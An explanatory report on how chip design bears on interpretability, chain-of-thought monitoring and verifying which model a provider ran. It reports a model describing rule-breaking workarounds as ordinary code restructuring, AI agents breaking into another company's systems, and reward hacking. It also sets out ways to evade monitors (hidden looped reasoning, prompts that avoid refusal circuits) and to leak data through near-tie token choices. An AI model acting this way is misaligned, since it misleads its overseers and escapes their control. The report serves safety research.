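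Young also retrained the autoencoder on the same model from a different random start. Fewer than 1% of the individual features closely matched those from the first run, although the broad types of feature recurred in similar numbers. Labels for single features may therefore be of little use after the autoencoder is retrained, even if the model hasn't changed.

Changes within the transformer family can also complicate interpretability research. In activation patching, a common method, researchers replace an activation in one layer and measure how the output changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the replacement may also change which experts later layers choose, making the activation's direct effect hard to separate from the effect of switching experts. Many studies also use the next predicted token to measure a behaviour, which is a problem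 for text diffusion models because they fill in many positions at once. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to text diffusion models.

A new architecture seems to delay interpretability research more than it wipes it out. Researchers can quickly adapt simple probes and steering vectors, but they need new methods to explain in detail how information moves between tokens. The large laboratories have also moved towards the simpler tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems during 2025. Architecture lock-in would most protect the detailed work, which the laboratories have been cutting back.

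### Weight-sparse transformers

The best-documented example of a model designed to be understood comes from OpenAI. In an ordinary dense model, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, and one neuron may take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

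Most of the models had eight layers, and all were trained on Python code generated by other OpenAI models. After every step, the training program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with dense matrices and increased the share of zeros over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The program also limited activations at each measured point to about one nonzero value in four.

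Gao and colleagues then measured how much of a model it took to perform a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one. For each task:

1. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
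2. A switched-off node always gave its average value over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input.
3. An optimiser looked for the fewest nodes that kept the error on the task below a fixed level.
4. They counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. These connections and nodes form the circuit for the task.

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

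The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore weaken the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

The follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), tested whether single weights have recognisable roles across all of a model's text. A program set one weight to zero, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rules also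 had to work on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes small models easier to understand, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

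Gao and colleagues report that sparse models achieve these gains only with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider such sparse models unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

Matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so a chip can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and their positions are random, the chance that a 16-by-16 block is empty is

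0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77

Although 99.9% of the weights are zero, the chip still has to process 23% of the blocks, so the arithmetic falls only by a factor of 4.4. If one weight in a hundred is nonzero, only about 8% of the blocks are empty. Nvidia's recent GPUs can work on blocks as large as 128 by 256, and a block that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average when one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

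Real data can have the same problem. In the graph of Wikipedia votes that Samartha and colleagues used to test their chip-design agent, only 2.1% of the entries were nonzero, yet 489 of the 576 blocks contained at least one of them.

A program can avoid the matrix units and handle each nonzero weight separately on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. On an H100, these reach about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the matrix units. If finding the nonzero weights took no time, this method would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes up much of the time.

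Structured sparsity works better on chips because the zeros are in predictable places. Nvidia's matrix units can skip two weights in every group of four, which at most doubles the speed of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup. A model could also have its nonzero weights grouped in blocks, as DeepSeek's sparse attention groups tokens. But restricting where connections can go could prevent the model from learning the small circuits that make it interpretable. How much structure it would take to do that is an open question.

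### Could AI-designed chips remove the penalty?

In principle, a chip that skipped every zero without overhead could remove much of the penalty for running a sparse model, since most of a GPU's work on such a model is multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues argue that no chip can skip zeros without overhead. The chip would need extra wiring to carry any weight from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

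Existing AI-designed accelerators fall well short of offsetting the efficiency penalty of weight-sparse transformers. For a layer whose zeros followed a regular pattern, the agent of Samartha and colleagues improved performance per watt by a factor of 17 over a standard accelerator that already skipped empty blocks. For a BERT layer with scattered zeros, its best design improved it by a factor of 4.4. If the 4.4-fold gain carried over to weight-sparse transformers, it would reduce a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times to about 23 to 230 times. This comparison is rough because 12% of the BERT layer's weights were nonzero, and a much sparser layer leaves more room for improvement. The agent was also limited to adjusting an existing design built around dense blocks, and a new kind of circuit might do better.

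Training is harder to speed up. Calculating how each weight should change involves multiplying two dense matrices, even if most of the weights are zero. The optimiser, which applies the changes, also keeps running averages for every weight, including those currently set to zero. Gao and colleagues think better algorithms could reduce this overhead, but a chip alone wouldn't.

The chip would also probably cost more than it saved. By the break-even formula, a chip that cost $50 million to design and cut running costs twentyfold would recover its design cost only if running weight-sparse models would otherwise cost about $53 million. These models are research tools, so nobody is likely to spend that much on running them.

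Hardwired weights might suit a finished sparse model much better, though this is an inference not found in any of these papers. If a chip's metal wiring encodes the weights, as Liu and colleagues propose, the designers could leave out the connections with zero weights. The chip wouldn't need to find or move the remaining weights while it ran. This could remove much of the inefficiency of running a sparse model, but not of training it.

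Weight-sparse transformers are therefore not a clear case of architecture lock-in. If Gao and colleagues are right about the wiring, these models would be less competitive than dense ones on any chip with loadable weights, even though today's chips widen the gap. They can still be useful without competing. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then looking for their circuit patterns in larger dense models.

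They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges translating between their activations. Changing a single number in the sparse model could make the dense model more likely to close a quotation with the wrong mark. For a large model, they propose doing this only for a narrow topic such as deception, which would limit the compute needed. Anyone could do this research on ordinary GPUs.

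### Reading activations on specialised chips

Access to activations now matters outside research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Tools that translate internal activity into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

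Researchers are also developing simpler monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can efficiently detect, in real time, when a model is reward hacking, or cheating to earn a good score.

On a GPU, reading activations takes little bandwidth. For a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, the activations after every layer come to

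80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

At 10,000 tokens per second across all users, the activations amount to 13 gigabytes per second, or 0.3% of a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Storing them all is harder, since a day's activations would fill more than a petabyte. A probe avoids this by reducing each activation to a single score, which takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion to run a dense model with 70 billion weights.

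Translating activations into text takes far more computation than running a probe. In a natural language autoencoder, the model that writes the descriptions starts as a full copy of the model under study. If each description were a hundred tokens long, describing one activation for every token of an answer would require generating about a hundred times as much text as the answer itself. A company would have to use such a tool on a small sample of activations, or only after a probe had found something suspicious.

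The architecture also affects what an investigator can recover. A recurrent layer keeps only its latest state. In the model Young studied, saving that state would take 16,384 numbers per attention head for every token. Saving the two vectors that make up each update would take only 256, and an investigator could reconstruct the state from those vectors and a few more numbers that control how the state fades.

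The effects of specialised chips on this kind of access can be inferred from how the chips work. Programmers often save time by fusing several operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to main memory. On a programmable chip, someone can write a second version of the kernel that also saves the activations or feeds them to a probe. That version may run more slowly, but AI systems now write good kernels cheaply. OpenAI's Jalapeño should allow this because programmers control where its data goes.

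A chip that hardwires a sequence of operations may not let researchers read the activations between two layers. If its designers don't provide a way to do this, nobody can add one after the design is sent for manufacturing. Steering also requires a way to write to the residual stream between those layers. Google's reported Frozen v2 could fix Gemini's operations and still expose the residual stream, but only if its designers plan for it.

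An automated chip search could make matters worse without anyone intending it. Samartha and colleagues' agent removed a unit that its workload never used. Similarly, a search that scores chips only on tokens per watt could remove the circuits for reading activations, because they don't improve the score. A simple remedy is to include a monitored model in the workloads, so that a chip that can't run the monitor scores badly.

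Inference-only chips may also lack support for backward passes, which trace how a change in one number affects later ones. Researchers need backward passes to build some tools, such as the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer. This is a small problem, because researchers can build the lens on a GPU holding the same weights, and the finished lens needs just one matrix multiplication per layer.

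If a chip exposes no activations, the operator can replay finished conversations on a GPU with the same weights. The GPU could process each conversation in a single prefill, which is much faster than generating it, and compute nearly the same activations. The operator could check a sample of conversations this way, but usually too late to stop a harmful action.

### Correcting a model with hardwired weights

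When developers find a fault in an ordinary model, they can retrain it and load the new weights onto the same chips. They can't do this when the weights are hardwired into the chip. On Taalas's HC1 chip, users can only load a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of a layer.

An adapter could probably approximate steering. If some combination of a layer's inputs stays roughly constant, the adapter can use it to add a nearly fixed vector to the layer's output, much as a steering vector does.

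An adapter's inner dimension limits how many neurons it can exactly silence. A feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its neurons, and neuron j contributes its activation aⱼ times a fixed vector wⱼ. To silence that neuron, the adapter has to add −aⱼwⱼ, which takes up one of its inner dimensions. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 can therefore silence any 16 neurons in a layer, or about 0.1% of the 14,336 in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the HC1. That might be enough for a behaviour that depends on a few known neurons, but dense models tend to spread their computations more widely, which would put many behaviours beyond such exact removal.

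An adapter trained on examples of good behaviour could do more, but it might only cover up the fault. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hardwired weights remain on the chip after an adapter is added, so anyone able to clear the adapter's memory would get the original model back.

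If an adapter can't fix a serious fault, the operator has to switch the chips off or restrict their use. Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a finished model into new chips, and the owner also loses the money spent on the old ones. The delay and the loss give the owner a reason to keep a faulty model running. An operator with spare GPUs could serve a corrected model in the meantime, but if hardwired chips handled 90% of the traffic, the remaining GPUs would be far too few. Chips inside products that customers own would be even harder to withdraw.

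One benefit of hardwiring a model into a chip is that its weights don't change for as long as the chip is in use. A company that replaces its model every six months has to rebuild its trained interpretability tools six times in three years, whereas with a hardwired model it would build them once and researchers would have time to test them thoroughly. Adapters would change some activations, but Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning tends to reuse the functions neurons already had, so much of what researchers learned about the original model should still apply.

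Attackers get the same three years to study a hardwired model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that someone who knows which circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests can design prompts that avoid activating it. Against a hardwired model, such a prompt could keep working until the owner blocks it with an adapter or an outside filter. Monitors can also fail when users start asking new kinds of questions, even if the weights never change.

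Researchers can study a fixed model without a hardwired chip by saving a copy of the weights. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's report that its investigators could not query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. A policy of keeping such models available to investigators would have solved that problem whatever chip the model ran on.

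## Whether models keep reasoning in readable text

Language models usually solve hard problems by first writing out their reasoning, called the chain of thought. Many developers have a second model, called a monitor, read this text and flag signs of harmful plans. The monitor works the same way whatever chip the first model runs on, but it misses any reasoning that model doesn't write down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, and have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. On hard enough tasks, they also can't reach the answer without writing. This need gives stronger protection than the tendency, which training could change, but it depends on the model's architecture.

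### Why a transformer has to write

Information in a transformer can move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but never back down to an earlier layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore do only 60 layers' worth of computation in sequence. To continue from the result, it has to write a token, which enters the first layer at the next step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows theoretically that writing out steps lets transformers do serial computation they otherwise couldn't.

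If a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than one pass through the model allows, some of the planning should appear in the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write by imitating human writing. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the incriminating part of the reasoning could stay out of the text, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning.

They call the opportunity fragile. Heavy reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift away from ordinary language, and training models to write reasoning that looks good could make the text a less accurate record of how they reason. A new architecture could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. They recommend that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such an architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring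 (2025)* also says that safety arguments built on monitoring need advanced AIs to remain language models with readable reasoning, unless another model can translate their internal reasoning into text.

### Measuring unseen reasoning

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do out of sight. They treat the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Then

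opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(fᵤ), over every readable point u

Here fᵤ is the function that computes u from earlier readable points, and Depth(fᵤ) is the smallest number of sequential steps in which a circuit of reasonable size can compute fᵤ. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace almost any long computation.

A neuron with four inputs, for example, multiplies each input by a weight (one step), adds the four results in pairs (two steps) and applies its activation function (one step), for a depth of four. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps, so widening a model adds little depth, while adding layers adds a lot. Hand calculations put the depth at no more than 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth.

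Mixture-of-experts models add weights mostly in parallel, which also keeps depth low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is rough because the first model had only 28 layers and its calculation assumed much shorter texts.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules for which points count as readable. The model must have learned the tokens from human-understandable material, and developers must not add new symbols or train the model to use tokens as a code for its activations. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they estimate

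depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. They find that no open-weight model with a readable chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Their totals aren't comparable with Brown-Cohen and colleagues', because the two papers count different operations as one step.

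The measure shows what an architecture permits but not what a trained model does with it. It also doesn't rise if the text becomes garbled during ordinary training. But anyone who knows the design can calculate it before training starts.

### Ways to reason without writing

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one in 2025 called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and uses 32 passes. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the model's final hidden vector back into the first layer in place of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold 131,072 bits.

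| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers |
| Transformer looped r times | r passes |
| Reasoning in vectors for n steps | n passes |
| Recurrent network with a nonlinear update | Grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Text diffusion that passes on only readable tokens | One pass |
| Text diffusion that also passes on hidden vectors | One pass for each round of refinement |
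| Hidden memory kept between conversations | No limit set by the model's size or the text's length |

In the 60-layer example, looping twice raises the depth from 5,160 to 10,320, and 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors raise it to about 5.2 million.

State-space models are less worrying than one might expect of recurrent models, because their updates are linear and a program can combine many of them in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues find that Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. They are somewhat more concerned about Kimi K3, whose form of linear attention gives it a higher depth per layer.

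How much a text diffusion model reasons in readable text depends on whether people can read what it passes between rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* calculated that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable because the model passes hidden vectors along with its draft text. They accept that researchers can often work out what the vectors encode, but expect this to get harder as models grow.

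### Looped models at scale

Looping has recently become competitive in medium-sized models. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights that applies every layer twice. They compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-weight model that took the same time to train. Loopie started behind, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. In a separate test on small models, the benefit per extra pass was largest at two passes.

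A much larger model may also use loops. Fortune (2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how much the model loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of the models OpenAI released just before it. They estimate that even doubling the depth equals years of depth growth in ordinary transformers.

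Astra can do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

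It's unclear how much of this comes from the architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping doesn't itself suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger would also reduce its need to write. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

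### Hidden loops and memory bandwidth

Chip design could favor looping because, by the roofline rule, a chip generating text for a few users spends most of its time fetching weights. If the chip fetches weights once and applies them r times, it does r times as much arithmetic per byte fetched, and the extra passes use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

The illustrative chip from the first section performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and fetches 4 terabytes per second. Fetching a block of layers with 160 million 8-bit weights takes 40 microseconds, and the arithmetic for one pass through the block for one user takes 0.32 microseconds. The table gives the time per token in microseconds, assuming that the chip fetches the next block while it repeats the current one.

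| Users served together | One block, one pass | One block, eight passes | Eight different blocks, one pass each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| 16 | 40 | 41 | 320 |
| 60 | 40 | 154 | 320 |
| 125 | 40 | 320 | 320 |

With up to about 16 users, seven extra passes through the same block add almost no time. With 125 users, the arithmetic units are already busy, so eight passes take eight times as long as one, and looping is no faster than using eight different blocks.

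The weights also have to fit in on-chip memory. Two blocks, at 320 megabytes, would fit in the 384 megabytes on Google's TPU 8i. Ironwood has 128 megabytes and couldn't hold even one block, so it would have to fetch at least some of the weights again on every pass. If the whole model stays on the chip, writing another token doesn't require fetching weights either, so a hidden pass loses its advantage.

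Hidden loops therefore save the most when the repeated part fits on the chip but the whole model doesn't. That favours Loopie's design, which repeats each layer before moving to the next, over designs that repeat the whole stack. Loopie would probably save less than the table suggests, because its router may pick different experts on the second pass.

The table also leaves out two drawbacks of extra passes. Each extra pass adds small dependent steps, and GPUs lose time on every one. Each pass also normally stores its own keys and values, so two passes per token fill the KV cache twice as fast as one. Geiping and colleagues proposed sharing the cache between passes, which would reduce memory use. But the version that saves the most memory could also be the hardest to monitor, because with a shared cache, a late pass on one token could leave hidden results for an early pass on the next. Sheffield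 and colleagues warn that opaque serial depth would then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

### Faster written tokens

Chips that generate tokens faster reduce the delay that written reasoning adds. At the top speeds OpenAI measured with DeepSeek R1, a 2,000-token chain of thought would take 11.8 seconds on Nvidia's GB300 and 2.9 seconds on Jalapeño.

Suppose a looped version of the model needed half as many tokens, each taking 20% longer. It would save the user 4.7 seconds on the GB300 but only 1.1 seconds on Jalapeño, so a company that wants quick answers would have less reason to hide the reasoning on Jalapeño. But the looped version would use 40% less time on either chip, so a company trying to cut its computing bill would have the same proportional incentive on both.

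### Which way chips push

The balance between these pressures is inferred from how the chips work, not measured. Current GPUs probably favor hidden loops on balance, because their arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. The effect should be strongest in services that give a few users very fast answers, and weak in large services that batch many users. Hardwired weights could add a separate incentive, because a company that can fit only 8 billion weights on a chip could get more computation from the same area by using them several times.

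Training mostly discourages deep loops because it already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so each extra pass adds nearly its full computing time. *Solve the Loop (2026)* cites a finding that a recurrent model can take as much raw arithmetic to train as an ordinary model ten times larger. Gao and colleagues measured an exception in Loopie when it used two passes. Storing half as many layers freed enough memory for each GPU to process twice as many texts at once, and the more efficient training let them do about 1.42 times as much transformer-layer computation in the same time.

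Reasoning in vectors faces a larger obstacle. When a transformer trains on existing text, it processes all the tokens in parallel. A model that reasons like Coconut must finish each vector before starting the next, which creates long chains of dependent steps that GPUs handle inefficiently. The lock-in to parallel matrix multiplication may therefore have helped keep reasoning readable, and AI-designed chips that ran sequential steps efficiently could weaken that protection.

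AI-driven co-design could also find hidden loops without anyone looking for them. A joint search that minimises cost(a, h) for a given quality has no reason to prefer written reasoning. Developers could add a limit:

choose a and h to minimise cost(a, h), subject to quality(a) ≥ target and opaque depth(a) ≤ limit

This limit would take little effort to enforce, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator takes a few seconds per design. It would have to apply to the largest number of passes the model can usefully run, since operators can raise the number after training in some looped models.

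### Readable text can still mislead

A model with a shallow architecture can still write text that doesn't reflect its real reasoning. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, using only Astra's chain of thought. The monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. In some tests, the gap remained even when the two models wrote the same amount. OpenAI also made controlled changes to the task that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought presented the answers as if it had reached them independently of those changes.

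In another test, the models got coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Sol tended to say openly that its workaround bypassed the constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that took Astra's text at face value would be misled whether or not Astra intended it.

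Written reasoning remains useful despite these failures. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires it to write. The failures therefore mostly undermine the first of Korbak and colleagues' reasons, the habit of writing things down. The second reason still seems to hold, but for fewer tasks as models do more in a single pass. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing."

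Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable (2026)* reports that training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper does not establish whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. Such training can make a model more likely to write out its reasoning, but it can't make the text necessary for a problem the model can already solve internally.

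## Verifying which model ran and what it computed

An outsider learns little from interpretability tools and monitors if the operator ran a different model from the one it declared. A customer may want evidence that a cloud company served the full model and not a compressed version that costs less to run. A government may want evidence that a rival's data centre only answered users' requests and didn't train a new model. The party making such a claim is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier.

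The most direct check is to repeat a random sample of the computations. Repeating an answer takes only a single prefill, so it is cheaper than generating it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, works out how many samples a verifier needs. If a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks k of them,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

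If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting systematic cheating than at detecting a few very harmful outputs.

The harder problem is that two honest runs often don't match.

### Why honest runs differ

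Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format can't hold −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

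*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The number of requests that the server handles together varies. When there are few, the software splits each long sum between several GPU cores, some of which would otherwise sit idle, and then combines the parts. When there are many, each core can work through whole sums by itself. People often blame the random order in which cores finish, but this is mostly not the cause. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

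The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Using different chips introduces further differences. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in Nvidia's Ampere GPUs add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while those in the newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit. The software may also choose different kernels on different chips. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic tuning on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it chose the same settings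 on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. The generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

These differences matter most for models that write long chains of thought. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and change a model's accuracy.

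### Checks that allow for small differences

One solution is to accept results that are close enough. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values and compares them. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them less.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC accepts a record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close where the exponents agree. Honest runs with different GPUs or attention kernels produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

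TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the same honest runs. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

TOPLOC also can't verify how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text and submit the valid values from that run.

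Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. In Token-DiFR, the provider and verifier use the same random seed, so both add the same noise gᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ for each possible token:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The model picks the token with the highest z. The verifier subtracts the z of the provider's token from the z of the token it would have picked itself. The difference is zero when the two tokens match, as they do for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. A small difference probably comes from rounding, and a large one is suspicious.

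Because the text is the evidence, the provider has nothing extra to compute or send. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion weights, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weight compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights but, like TOPLOC, can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

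Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a verifier that checked 1,000 batches of tokens a day would get about ten false alarms. A customer could test the provider again, but a government would need much stronger evidence before accusing another of breaking a treaty.

Higher precision reduces the number of honest mismatches but can't eliminate them. A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that near-ties become rarer in proportion to the size of the gap, which gives roughly

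chance that a token changes ≈ ½ × ρ × shift

where the shift is how far the gap between the two candidates' scores moves from one GPU to another, and ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 in their models. With ρ at 0.1 and the typical shift of 0.063 for 16-bit arithmetic, about 0.3% of tokens change, so a 500-token answer has a 79% chance of changing somewhere. With 32-bit arithmetic the typical shift is 0.000018, and the chance falls to about 0.05%.

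Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator can exploit any differences the verifier accepts. At each near-tie, for example, the operator could choose the token that encodes one bit of a secret. By the same figures, about 0.6% of tokens would allow this. A service generating a trillion tokens a day could leak about 0.8 gigabytes a day, enough to smuggle out a model with a trillion 4-bit weights in a little under two years.

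### Checks that require an exact match

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of server load by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server handles. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman question were then identical. The kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had done little to optimise the kernels.

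Others have since built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to a widely used serving system, and DeepSeek reports that those in DeepSeek-V4 cause little slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text with ordinary fast kernels, replays it in a fixed order and rolls back whenever the two outputs differ.

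Cankaya shows that a verifier can get exact matches even from ordinary kernels if the prover records:

- the exact type of chip
- the weights, in the number format used
- how the model was divided between chips
- the versions of the software and kernels
- the number of requests processed together at each step

When these were held constant, repeated runs of unmodified serving software gave identical results, even on A100s rented from two cloud companies. Some compressed models were exceptions because their kernels let cores add to a shared total in whatever order the cores finished.

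The verifier also needs the exact prompt. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the date, and when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made as many as 37.6% of answers appear to differ between GPUs.

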